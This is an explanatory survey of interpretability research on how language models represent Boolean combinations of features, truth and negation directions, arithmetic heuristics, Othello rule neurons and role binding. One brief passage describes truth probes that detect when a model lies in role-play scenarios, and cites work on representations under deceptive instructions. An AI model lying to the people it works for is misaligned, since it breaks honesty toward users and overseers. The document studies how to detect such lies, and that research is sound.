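Transformers with suitable weights can compute AND, OR and XOR, but that doesn't show that trained language models compute them over their own features. Researchers have gathered three kinds of evidence on whether they do. A linear probe may be able to read a combination from an activation vector. An intervention may show that the model's output depends on the combination. The Boolean rule may also hold for combinations of properties that were missing from the data used to find it. Success with a probe doesn't imply either of the other two results.

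### XOR from seemingly arbitrary pairs

If two on-off features have their own directions and add together, their four combinations form the corners of a parallelogram. A straight line can separate the corner where both features are on from the other three, so a linear probe can read AND even if no neuron computes it. The same is true of OR. XOR is true at two opposite corners, and no straight line can separate those from the other two, so a linear probe that reads XOR must rely on something besides the two features.

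Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, tested a suggestion by Rohin Shah that language models often make XOR readable too. The test used true and false sentences about which country a city is in, with and without "not". Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". A probe on layer 14 of Llama 2 13B could tell with near-perfect accuracy whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present in held-out sentences, although the model has no obvious use for this XOR. The same happened with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

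High accuracy on the training sentences alone would mean little. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) explains why using Cover's theorem. In a high-dimensional space, a flat boundary can produce almost any yes-or-no labelling of a set of points, as long as there are fewer than about twice as many points as dimensions. Marks trained the probe on about 2,400 sentences in 5,120 dimensions, so it could have fitted random labels. The finding therefore rests on the held-out accuracy, although the held-out sentences contained the same four combinations of "Alice" and "not" as the training sentences.

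Probes do not recover the XOR of every pair of features. OR agrees with XOR on three of the four combinations, so a probe can score 75 per cent on XOR by reading OR instead. One reader who replied to Marks paired "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model. The probes scored above 90 per cent on each feature but at most 75 per cent on their XOR. In Pythia-70M, another reader found an XOR score above 75 per cent only in the last layer, at one point in training.

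A third reader pointed out that AND is automatically linearly separable when the features are binary, but may not be when they are graded. Suppose two values vary between 0 and 1, and each feature counts as present above 0.5. The points (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) each lack one feature, but the point halfway between them, (0.7, 0.7), has both. No straight line can put the midpoint on one side and both endpoints on the other.

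### What makes XOR readable

Let $s$ and $t$ be the two features in the sign code. The average activation vector for each of the four combinations can always be written as

$$x = \mu + s\,u + t\,v + st\,w$$

where $\mu$, $u$, $v$ and $w$ are fixed vectors. This is the Fourier expansion from the section on logic, applied to each entry of the vector. If the features simply add up, $w$ is zero. If they don't, and $w$ points out of the plane of $u$ and $v$, a probe can read XOR along it, provided that other variation doesn't drown it out.

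Almost any interaction between the features produces such a term. The expansion of AND, for example, contains $\tfrac{1}{2}st$, so a neuron that computes AND also makes XOR readable. Suppose the first feature alone gives the vector $(2, 0, 0)$, the second alone gives $(0, 2, 0)$, and both together give $(2, 2, 0.2)$ instead of $(2, 2, 0)$. The weighted sum $x_1 + x_2 - 20x_3$ is 0 when neither feature is on, 2 when one is on and 0 when both are. But an error of 0.05 in the third entry shifts the sum by 1, which is enough to reach a threshold midway between 0 and 2. Large readout weights also made XOR sensitive to noise in the toy networks of Newgas.

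The XOR in Llama also accounted for little of the variation in the activation vectors. When Marks ranked directions by how much the vectors varied along them, "not" matched the first direction and "Alice" the third, while their XOR became visible only beyond the fifth.

Marks and the readers who replied discussed several explanations, which fall into three groups.

| Explanation | Pairs whose XOR should be readable | Effect of removing only the XOR direction |
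|---|---|---|
| The model computes XOR because it is useful | Mainly pairs with a use | Worse predictions where the XOR matters |
| Nonlinear layers mix features at random | Almost any pair, more faintly for XORs of many features | Little specific effect |
| A feature's direction depends on context | Pairs that share attention heads or neurons | Slightly different readings of the original features |

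The first explanation is plausible for "not", because a model that handles negation needs to combine it with other features, but much less plausible for "banana". One reader suggested that early layers compute many combinations in advance because it isn't yet determined which ones later layers will need. If so, training that favours sparse networks should remove most of the unused ones.

Marks tested the random-mixing explanation by shuffling the numbers within each of Llama's weight matrices. A probe could still read "Alice" and "not", but its accuracy on their XOR was no higher than the 75 per cent that OR achieves. This is evidence against mixing by arbitrary weights alone. However, a reader passed artificial vectors through ten random ReLU layers and found that XOR was readable when the input contained many copies of each feature, but not when it contained only one. A trained model may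 contain more such copies than a shuffled one. Marks favoured a related explanation, in which a probe adds up weak signals from many useful features that happen to correlate with the AND of the pair.

In the third explanation, features compete for shared parts of the network. If one attention head carries information about both "Alice" and "not", it may output less information about "Alice" when "not" is also present. The direction for $s$ is then $u + tw$, which changes with $t$. But $s(u + tw) = su + st\,w$, the same expression as before, so a probe can't distinguish a direction that shifts with context from a separately computed XOR. An intervention could, but none of the experiments in the discussion changed the XOR direction and measured the model's output.

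Models also can't make every XOR readable. A reader used a theorem by Forster to show that reading all possible XORs among $n$ independent on-off features takes at least $2^{n/2}$ dimensions. A model with 5,120 dimensions therefore can't do this for 25 features.

### When a probe fails in a new context

The product term can make a probe for a single feature fail. Suppose $u$, $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular, and a researcher trains a probe for $s$ only on texts where $t = -1$. In these texts, $s$ moves the vector along $u - w$, so the probe learns that direction. On texts where $t = +1$, its reading is

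$$s\,(u + w)\cdot(u - w) = s\,\big(|u|^2 - |w|^2\big)$$

If $w$ is half as long as $u$, the reading has the right sign but is weaker, with a size of 0.75 instead of 1.25 when $|u| = 1$. The reading is zero if the two are equally long, and if $w$ is longer, the probe gets every answer wrong.

Marks found that a truth probe trained on sentences beginning with "Alice:" also worked on ones beginning with "Bob:", so the product term must be small for that pair. But a probe trained on sentences without "not" transferred much less well to sentences with it.

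### Truth and negation as a product of signs

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this second failure with a formula of the same kind. They recorded the activation vector at the final token of statements on six topics, along with their negations, and approximated it by

$$\hat{a} = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The offset $\mu_i$ is the average activation for the $i$-th set of statements, with affirmative and negated statements in separate sets. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both kinds of statement. Along the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$, true affirmative statements lie further out than false ones, but for negated statements the order is reversed.

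| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | $\tau p$ | Position relative to $\mu_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | $t_G + t_P$ |
| Paris is in Italy | −1 | +1 | −1 | $-t_G - t_P$ |
| Paris is not in Italy | +1 | −1 | −1 | $t_G - t_P$ |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | $-t_G + t_P$ |

In these examples, $\tau p$ is +1 whenever the sentence pairs Paris with France, whether or not it contains "not". The product therefore has a natural interpretation as the truth of the statement with any "not" removed. A model might first compute whether the city and country match, then multiply by the polarity to get the truth of the whole sentence. Then $\tau p$ would be the simpler feature, and truth would be the XOR of $\tau p$ and polarity.

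Bürger and colleagues measured separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. In Llama 3 8B, $t_G$ reached 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements together. On topics left out of training, $t_P$ scored close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

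Their classifier, TTPD, uses $t_G$ and a separate direction for polarity. On new topics it was right 93.9 per cent of the time, about the same as logistic regression at 94.6 per cent, but it did better on new kinds of material. In role-playing scenarios where the model sometimes lied, it correctly classified 93.8 per cent of 104 clear-cut replies, compared with 79 per cent for logistic regression. The two-dimensional pattern also appeared in Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 models.

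The formula doesn't establish that truth is a signed feature in the strict sense, because every statement in the data was either true or false, and subtracting the average from any binary feature makes one value positive and the other negative. Testing sentences that are neither true nor false, such as questions, would show whether zero has a meaning. Bürger and colleagues also did not intervene on the two directions, and listed this as future work.

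### Later tests of truth directions

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) used the same two-by-two design on Qwen2.5-1.5B. It computes the difference between the average vectors of true and false statements, separately for affirmative and negated ones. By the formula above, these differences are $2(t_G + t_P)$ and $2(t_G - t_P)$, so adding them isolates $t_G$ and subtracting them isolates $t_P$. In a separate test on curated pairs, a single truth axis found without training reached an AUROC of 0.938, while a full linear probe reached 0.989, so the single axis misses some of the information that the probe can read.

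*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities worked almost perfectly on new ones from layer 4 onward. On negated sentences, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 but improved in the middle layers.

The relative sizes of the two directions changed across the same layers. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third, and in later layers $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$. If these shares approximate $|w|^2$ and $|u|^2$, the equation for a probe's reading predicts reversed answers at layer 7, failure at layer 12 and success afterwards. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage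 in the computation, not a general property of truth directions.

They describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity. But a probe that read only polarity would give all negated sentences similar scores, so its AUROC on them would be near 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe ranked false negated sentences above true ones. This fits an early feature for whether the city and country belong together, with the model applying the negation later.

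Several studies also tested truth probes on AND and OR. TTPD, which Bürger and colleagues trained only on simple statements, beat logistic regression on sentences such as "It is the case both that … and that …". *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found that accuracy on logical combinations and open-domain facts peaked at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, two layers later than on simple statements. The model may need the extra layers to process the connective. In Gemma 2 9B, only TTPD gave a clean signal.

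A probe can separate true from false conjunctions and disjunctions even if the model hasn't computed AND or OR. Suppose the final token contains just the sum of the two parts' truth values, which is 2 if both are true, 0 if one is and −2 if neither is. Every true conjunction then scores higher than every false one, and the same holds for disjunctions, so the AUROC is 1 in both cases. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) counts a probe as generalising to conjunctions and disjunctions if its AUROC exceeds 0.5, which is an easy standard to meet. A test that requires one fixed threshold for both kinds of sentence is harder to pass, because a sum of 0 should count as false for AND and true for OR.

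Poulis and colleagues could read the truth of the counting statement "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" about as early as that of a conjunction, presumably because the model only has to check that both cities are in France. With five or six cities, truth became readable much later, as it did for arithmetic. They conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts and fail when the model has to compute and store intermediate results.

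### Negation that changes the answer

Evidence that models use a product of signs comes from Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*. They gave models one or three assumptions and a claim, and asked whether the claim was true, false or undetermined. Their proposed rule for one assumption is

$$r = m\,p_a\,p_c$$

where $p_a$ and $p_c$ are the polarities of the assumption and the claim, and $m$ is 1 if both describe the same event and 0 otherwise.

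| Assumption | Claim | $m$ | $p_a p_c$ | $r$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John did not visit A | John visited A | 1 | −1 | −1 | False |
| John did not visit A | John did not visit A | 1 | +1 | +1 | True |
| John did not visit A | John visited B | 0 | −1 | 0 | Undetermined |

The rule combines an on-off gate with two signs and produces a signed value in which zero is also meaningful. Three of seven open models solved more than 85 per cent of the problems in every test. Doan and colleagues studied two of these, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, in detail. In problems with three assumptions, adding or removing "not" in the relevant assumption shifted Qwen's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as the same change in an irrelevant assumption. For Phi, the ratio was 15.

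They used distributed alignment search to learn a 64-dimensional subspace of the activation vector for each variable. They then replaced only the activations in that subspace with those from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed as the rule predicts. For example, reversing the claim's polarity should change "true" to "false" if the events match, but should leave "undetermined" unchanged if they don't. The method could also pass this test by copying the other prompt's answer, so they included cases in which copying gives the wrong result.

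The best reported success rates on the hardest of these checks were 88 per cent in Qwen and 77 per cent in Phi for the claim's polarity, and 70 and 68 per cent for the assumption's polarity. These results meet the second standard, since changing the variable changes the output, but the rule doesn't describe the models perfectly. The experiment also doesn't show that either model stores polarity as a single signed number, because each replacement covered 64 dimensions.

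All test events were new, and the representations transferred to other ways of expressing negation and partly to MNLI, a broader set of inference problems. The relative polarity $p_a p_c$ transferred less freely, because its transfer depended on whether the events matched. The product has the same meaning in the formula whether or not the events match, but the models seem to represent it differently depending on context, or perhaps only when the problem requires it.

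### Rule-like neurons in an Othello model

OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, which involves a more complicated combination of conditions. A player must trap a line of the opponent's discs between a new disc and one of the player's own already on the board, and then flips the trapped discs. In a simple case, a move is legal if its square is empty AND the next square in some direction holds an opponent's disc AND the one after that holds the player's own. A move is legal if such a condition holds in at least one direction, so the conditions for different directions are combined with OR.

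Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules in the model's MLP neurons. For each neuron, they trained a regression decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activation from a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. A tree might predict 2.4 if C3 is empty, D3 holds an opponent's disc and E3 holds the player's own, and 0.1 otherwise. The path to the high value is an AND of three conditions.

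The conditions in these rules are on-off, but the predicted activation is graded. Extracting only the paths to high activations leaves out whatever the smaller activations contribute, which is the same problem as with weakly active SAE latents. A good fit shows that the neuron follows the pattern, but not that the model uses it. Showing that requires removing the neurons for one pattern and checking that the model stops predicting the corresponding legal moves but still predicts the others.

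Rules for individual neurons may not explain a whole layer. The essay *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* proposes a rough circuit in which attention copies each disc's colour from earlier moves. It also proposes, then disproves, a theory of how the MLP layers work out which discs to flip. The essay treats this failure as mild evidence that OthelloGPT does not rely on a collection of independent rules in individual neurons. A different set of rules could still be correct, since only one specific theory was disproved.

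### Arithmetic as a sum of votes

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues report that language models do simple arithmetic using many neurons that each detect a pattern. One neuron may respond when the result lies in a certain range, and another when it ends in a certain digit. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and these increases add up. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work for 37 + 15.

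| Possible answer | Result is 50–59 | Result ends in 2 | Result is 45–54 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 54 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 42 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 62 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Only 52 fits all three patterns, so it has the highest total. The model has in effect taken the AND of three conditions without a neuron that represents the conjunction. Each condition either holds or doesn't, but the votes are graded. If the vote for the last digit fell from 2 to 0.5, 52 would still have the highest total, with 3.5 against 3 for 54, but softmax would make it only about 1.6 times as likely as 54, down from about 7.4 times.

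Each pattern can itself contain Boolean steps. For a sum to end in 2, the last digits of the two numbers must form one of ten pairs, such as 7 and 5 or 9 and 3. A neuron for this condition therefore responds either to an OR of ten ANDs or to features from earlier layers that already represent the answer.

The neurons are also imperfect detectors. One neuron in layer 30 promoted "5", "05" and "005", but the ten numbers it promoted most also included "948" and "891". Nikankin and colleagues classified it under two patterns, one for the digits of the result and one for results between 4 and 6. Such a neuron can still help if other neurons suppress the stray numbers.

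Probes alone would not reveal this mechanism. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that 1,445 of 1,620 candidate readings (89 per cent) were possible from models doing arithmetic. However, the directions for most pairs of concepts were more similar than chance would predict, partly because the concepts depend on the same digits. A probe for the size of a result may therefore succeed by reading its first digit. The paper concludes that probe accuracy is not evidence of structure specific to one concept.

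### Following propositional rules

Hong and colleagues studied explicit logic problems in *A Implies B* (2024), using Mistral-7B and a three-layer transformer. One problem for the three-layer model has the rules "K implies D", "V implies E", "D or E implies A", "P implies T" and "T implies S", and the facts that K is true, V is false and P is true. When asked about A, the model has to write a proof: K is true, so D is true, so A is true.

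The first letter of the proof requires the most work. The model has to find the rule that leads to A, trace it back to K and V, and pick the one that is true. The facts are on-off, but attention can select among them with graded scores. Suppose a head gives each fact 4 points if it belongs to the right chain and 4 if it is true. K scores 8, while V and P score 4 each, so K gets

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 2e^4} \approx 0.96$$

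of the attention. The head has combined "relevant" and "true" with a soft AND. It doesn't need a separate feature for "D or E", because finding one true premise is enough to start the proof. This is only one possible way to solve the problem, and an intervention on the head's scores would be needed to confirm it in a given model.

The problems use letters drawn at random from a set of 80 and list the rules in random order. There are more than $10^{15}$ ways to assign eight different letters, so a model can't succeed by memorising them. But every problem has the same structure, with one chain that has a connective and one that doesn't, so success on new letters doesn't show that the model can handle new arrangements of AND and OR.

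### Testing a rule on new combinations

To test whether a rule holds on new combinations, a researcher has to leave whole combinations out of the training data, not just individual sentences. Suppose they train a probe for the XOR of "Alice" and "not" only on sentences without "not". The XOR is the same as "Alice" in these sentences, so the probe will mostly learn to read "Alice". It will then get most answers wrong on sentences with "not", where the XOR is the opposite of "Alice". In the notation used earlier, the probe succeeds only if $w$ is longer than $u$. A probe for the faint XOR in Llama would almost certainly fail this test, although one trained on all four combinations could read the XOR nearly perfectly.

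*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) measures both abilities separately. It uses eight conditions and considers all 35 ways to divide them into two groups of four. Ordinary decoding accuracy comes from a classifier trained and tested on examples from all eight conditions. For cross-condition generalisation, the stricter measure, the classifier is trained on three conditions from each group and tested on the remaining two, and the results are averaged over all 16 ways to choose those two.

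If the eight conditions come from three on-off properties, one of the 35 divisions is the XOR of the first two properties. For each condition held out from this division, the training data includes a condition that differs from it only in the third property. The classifier is therefore trained on every combination of the first two properties and can learn their XOR. The test shows whether that XOR has the same direction when the third property changes.

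A harder version of this test trains a truth probe on affirmative sentences and tests it on negated ones. It is harder because the training data contain no negation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe fails in the early layers and succeeds in the middle ones. By the middle layers, the model has turned a combination of two features into a direction that a probe can use to identify true sentences without the value of either feature.

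## Binding roles, order and entities

"Alice helps Bob" and "Bob helps Alice" contain the same words, so they can switch on the same four features: Alice, Bob, a helper and a recipient of help. If the activation vector is just the sum of these features' directions, it is the same for both sentences, because order doesn't matter in a sum. Later layers can't recover the difference, whatever they compute, because identical inputs give identical outputs. To tell the sentences apart, a model also has to record who has which role. Researchers call this binding, and they call Alice and Bob the fillers and "helper" and "recipient" the roles.

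### Binding inside one vector

A model could have a separate feature for every combination of person and role, such as "Alice as helper". With 1,000 people and 20 roles, this would take 20,000 directions, which might fit in superposition. But the model would have to learn each direction separately, so learning to represent Alice as a helper would not help it represent her as a recipient.

Wattenberg and Viégas survey more systematic methods. In matrix binding, each role has a fixed matrix, and the model multiplies each filler by the matrix of its role before adding them up:

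$$r = Ax + By$$

Here $x$ is the helper and $y$ the recipient. For example, let Alice be $(1, 0)$ and Bob $(0, 1)$. Let $A$ leave vectors unchanged and let $B$ turn them by 90 degrees, so that $(u, v)$ becomes $(-v, u)$.

| Sentence | Helper, $Ax$ | Recipient, $By$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice helps Bob | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Bob helps Alice | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Alice helps herself | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
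| Bob helps himself | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) |

The four sums differ, so a suitable decoder can tell the sentences apart. But a single neuron can't read each role separately, because "Bob as helper" and "Alice as recipient" have the same direction. With four dimensions, $A$ can write the helper into the first two entries and $B$ can write the recipient into the last two. "Alice helps Bob" is then $(1, 0, 0, 1)$ and "Bob helps Alice" is $(0, 1, 1, 0)$. In a vector with thousands of entries, the two roles can share entries, because random matrices turn most directions into nearly perpendicular ones. The vector then holds twice as many features, which adds interference.

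Attention heads do something similar. A head multiplies whatever it copies by its own fixed matrix, so one head could copy helpers and another could copy recipients. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the match is not exact, because a head's matrix passes on only part of a vector and nothing guarantees that two heads will write the same feature in very different directions.

The tensor product instead gives each role a vector and multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of the role, which produces a matrix. If the helper role is $(1, 0)$ and the recipient role is $(0, 1)$, the two sentences become

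$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column holds the helper and the second the recipient. Multiplying the matrix by the helper role gives the first column, which is Alice in the first case and Bob in the second. These matrices, read column by column, contain the same four numbers as the four-dimensional vectors above. But if fillers and roles have 4,096 entries each, their product has almost 17 million, so a transformer would have to compress it into a much smaller vector.

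Matrix binding and tensor products would both make features harder to find. With matrix binding, a sparse autoencoder would probably learn separate latents for Alice as helper and Alice as recipient, with nothing to show that both represent Alice. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. Tensor products could be worse because 1,000 features can form a million pairs, many of which would be too rare for an autoencoder to learn. In their example, "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough to find even if "inspiring architecture" is not.

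### Links between tokens

A transformer keeps a vector for every token, so no single vector has to hold a whole relation. In "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand.", the tokens for Alice and France could share a tag. Two dimensions might hold $(1, 0)$ for both of them and $(0, 1)$ for Bob and Thailand. To answer a question about where Alice lives, the model would find the country whose tag matches hers. Alternatively, the token for France could also store a pointer, which is the position of the token for Alice.

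Wattenberg and Viégas discuss earlier evidence for both mechanisms in language models. Tags are hard to find with the usual search methods because a tag needs no fixed meaning. The tag $(1, 0)$ may belong to Alice in one text and to a table in the next, as long as different entities in the same text have different tags. An autoencoder that looks for recurring properties may therefore find nothing recognisable in the tags.

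### Binding with bits, signs and real numbers

Researchers have also hand-designed codes for binding, called vector-symbolic architectures. These codes represent each symbol by a long, usually random vector and bind two vectors into a third of the same length. The binding operation depends on what kind of numbers the vectors contain.

With zeros and ones, the operation is XOR. Since $x$ XOR $y$ is the same as $y$ XOR $x$, the code first rearranges the entries of one vector to mark its role. In the example below, the recipient's bits move one place to the right, and the last bit moves to the front.

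| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Alice | 1 1 0 1 0 |
| Bob | 1 0 0 1 1 |
| Bob, shifted | 1 1 0 0 1 |
| "Alice helps Bob": Alice XOR shifted Bob | 0 0 0 1 1 |
| Recovering Alice: XOR with shifted Bob again | 1 1 0 1 0 |

"Bob helps Alice" gives 1 1 1 1 0 instead. Anyone who knows one of the two people can recover the other exactly. Multiplying the bits (the same as AND) would not work, because a zero in one vector erases the corresponding bit of the other.

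With plus and minus ones, multiplying the vectors entry by entry does the job of XOR. Every entry multiplied by itself is 1, so multiplying by the role vector a second time recovers the filler. This code also allows several pairs to share one vector. Let $h$ and $e$ be the helper and recipient roles, $a$ Alice and $b$ Bob, and let $*$ stand for multiplication entry by entry. Then

$$h * (h * a + e * b) = a + h * e * b$$

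The last term looks like random noise. With 4,096 entries, its typical overlap with any stored symbol is about 1/64 of the overlap of Alice's vector with itself. An entry of zero would break this code because it erases whatever it multiplies. A signed feature that uses zero for "neither" is therefore a poor role marker for this kind of binding.

Real numbers allow fillers with different strengths, so a model could represent uncertainty about who helped by binding Alice at 0.7 and Bob at 0.3. But multiplying by the role a second time no longer recovers the filler exactly, and dividing by the role magnifies errors wherever one of its entries is small. Dividing by 0.1, for instance, turns an error of 0.05 into 0.5. The product alone also isn't enough to tell which factor was weak, because halving $h$ gives the same product as halving $a$.

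A binary vector-symbolic code differs from a set of binary features because only the whole pattern of bits in the table represents "Alice", not any single bit. Wattenberg and Viégas note that such codes need extremely large vectors, and that searches for these codes in trained networks have had mixed results.

### Order as a difference in strength

All the methods so far distinguish roles by direction or by a change to the whole pattern. A model can also use strength alone, which amounts to matrix binding with two matrices that only rescale. *Order by Scale*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that a small transformer with attention but no MLPs stores the order of two tokens in this way. With $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$, the two orders might be

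$$0.7a + 0.3b = (0.7,\ 0.3) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.3a + 0.7b = (0.3,\ 0.7)$$

Both tokens are present in both vectors, and only their relative strength shows which came first. Replacing every positive value with 1 would give $(1, 1)$ for both and erase the order. Doubling the whole vector would preserve the order, because 1.4 and 0.6 are in the same ratio as 0.7 and 0.3. The recurrent networks described earlier instead used a token's absolute scale to mark its position.

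Attention produces such sums easily. If a head attends to just two tokens and one scores 0.85 higher than the other, their shares are about 0.7 and 0.3. The drawback is a smaller margin for error. In the example, the two values are 0.4 apart, so errors of 0.2 in opposite directions would make them equal. With five tokens, equally spaced shares from 1/15 to 5/15 are only about 0.07 apart.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, a 2026 follow-up, trained autoencoders on this toy model, whose task is to copy two tokens in order. In one autoencoder, a single latent tracked how much more the model attended to the first token than to the second, with a correlation of 0.807. For 98 per cent of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. Some of these could still matter for a few tokens, because a rarely active latent can have only a small correlation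 across all the data.

Scaling the latent made the model swap 49.8 per cent of all its outputs, and 77.8 per cent of those where the latent was active. Scaling leaves zero unchanged, so the latent must have been active for about 64 per cent of outputs. The model needs only to distinguish which token got more attention, so one threshold in the latent's range might be enough to decide the order. But if that threshold is above zero, both orders can occur while the latent is active, and its strength separates them.

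These results show that training can produce a code in which strength represents order. They come from an artificial task and a model without MLPs, and *Order by Scale* leaves the search for the same mechanism in language models to future work.

### A grid of entities and relations

Most 2026 studies of language models looked for roles in directions. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) gave Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B short texts in which several people or objects each had several attributes. In one text, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, and Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The researchers numbered the entities and relations in the order they appear in the text.

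| | Relation 1: comes from | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

They then looked for these two numbers in the activation vectors of the attributes. A linear method using two to five directions in a middle layer could recover both, and the attributes roughly formed a grid along the two main directions. Across 13 patterns of text, including some where the entities had different sets of relations, the fit explained about 95 per cent of the variance in the numbers.

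To test whether the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues asked questions such as "Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which don't name the relation. They then moved the vector for "Berlin" to different points on the plane. The model's score for "Berlin" was highest in the cell for entity 2 and relation 2 and fell smoothly with distance from the centre. Shifting the relation number of "Perm" in the question moved the model's preference towards the answer for the next relation. Changes along random directions had little or no effect.

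The numbers are discrete labels, but the models store them as positions on a graded scale. The score declines smoothly, which looks more like attention that compares positions, as in the line-length circuit of Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the models treated each cell as a single state, the score should stay level within the cell and drop at its edge. The positions also reflect more than a count, since relations with similar meanings, such as hating and disliking a job, had similar positions.

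Dai and colleagues' method can read bindings that go against a stereotype. One text describes a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, then states that the person in Canada is female. The method linked "female" to the right person in 94 per cent of such texts, and in 95 per cent of texts that followed the stereotype. However, nearly all the texts were artificial, and a grid fitted on one subject area didn't transfer well to another until the researchers shifted the vectors by the average difference between the areas.

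### Adding a name to a role

The model uses a grid position to determine which entity an attribute belongs to. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) examined how names attach to roles. They tested 11 open models, with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters, on 14 kinds of relational problem. A typical text is "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol."

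The researchers recorded the model's vectors for a second text with the same structure and different names, "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona." They then replaced the vectors for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve". The model now named Alice as Eve's mother. It should have named Daisy if Eve's vectors contained the attribute "has mother Daisy". The model also treated Carol, who appears only in the second half of the original text, as Eve's daughter, so Eve had taken over Beth's role in the whole family.

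Qin and colleagues propose that the vector for name $n$ in role $s$ is approximately a sum:

$$a(n, s) \approx \phi_{\text{name}}(n) + \phi_{\text{role}}(s)$$

If so, the difference between two roles should be the same for every name. The researchers computed this difference from one name in two roles, then added it to one person's vector in a new text and subtracted it from another's. In most kinds of problem, most models then answered as if the two people had exchanged roles. The evidence is mainly charts of shifts in answer probabilities, with 50 trials per condition.

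Adding a name to a role binds them only if each vector holds one pair. If a single vector held both pairs from "Alice helps Bob", the binding would disappear:

$$(\text{Alice} + \text{helper}) + (\text{Bob} + \text{recipient}) = (\text{Bob} + \text{helper}) + (\text{Alice} + \text{recipient})$$

In Qin and colleagues' texts, the pairs can stay separate because each name has its own token. Keeping pairs separate in a vector that summarises a whole sentence requires a different method.

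Their experiments also tested for another kind of graded code. A model could give everyone a numbered position in the family tree, such as generation 0 for Alice, −1 for Beth and −2 for Carol, and work out distant relations from these numbers. The researchers took the vectors for the second half of a version that begins "Alice has mother Beth", which puts Carol in Alice's own generation, and inserted them into the original text. The models mostly still treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter. This suggests that they store separate links between pairs of people and combine them when asked a question. In some family-tree problems, however, the answers moved towards Carol's position in the other text.

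### Whole sentences in one vector

A full stop at the end of a sentence can hold information about all the words before it. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether such vectors have the form of a compressed tensor product:

$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is a filler, such as "baker", $r_i$ is its role, such as "subject", and $\otimes$ is the tensor product. The matrix $W$ compresses the result, and $b$ is an offset. The researchers fitted all these quantities to the vectors for full stops in seven language models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B. Separately, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the sentence from the real vector. When they gave the decoder the fitted vector instead, it correctly reconstructed every simple sentence of the form "The spy helped the poet".

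For more complex sentences, the decoder often did better with the fitted vectors than with the real ones. In a middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, it was 96 per cent accurate with the fitted vectors and 71 per cent with the real ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has the structure only approximately and that the formula supplies a clean copy of it. The improvement alone doesn't show that whatever the formula leaves out is noise, because the researchers built the fitted vectors from the correct words and roles. McCoy and colleagues also suggest that the deviations from the formula may give neural networks abilities that purely symbolic systems lack.

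They then tested whether GPT-OSS can work with fitted vectors, using six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python code and grammar. They replaced the vectors of the input tokens in all 25 layers, except for fixed parts of the prompt. With roles chosen to suit the task, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. They also edited single pairs. When they moved "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model continued as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3 per cent of the time on average.

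Another test shows that the formula doesn't just memorise a vector for each pair. The researchers left some pairs out of the fitting, such as a particular word as the subject, then tested sentences that contained them. If the vector didn't combine words and roles systematically, the best strategy for three new pairs would be to guess which word goes in which place, which succeeds one time in six. The formula did better than this in five of GPT-OSS's six tasks, all except arithmetic.

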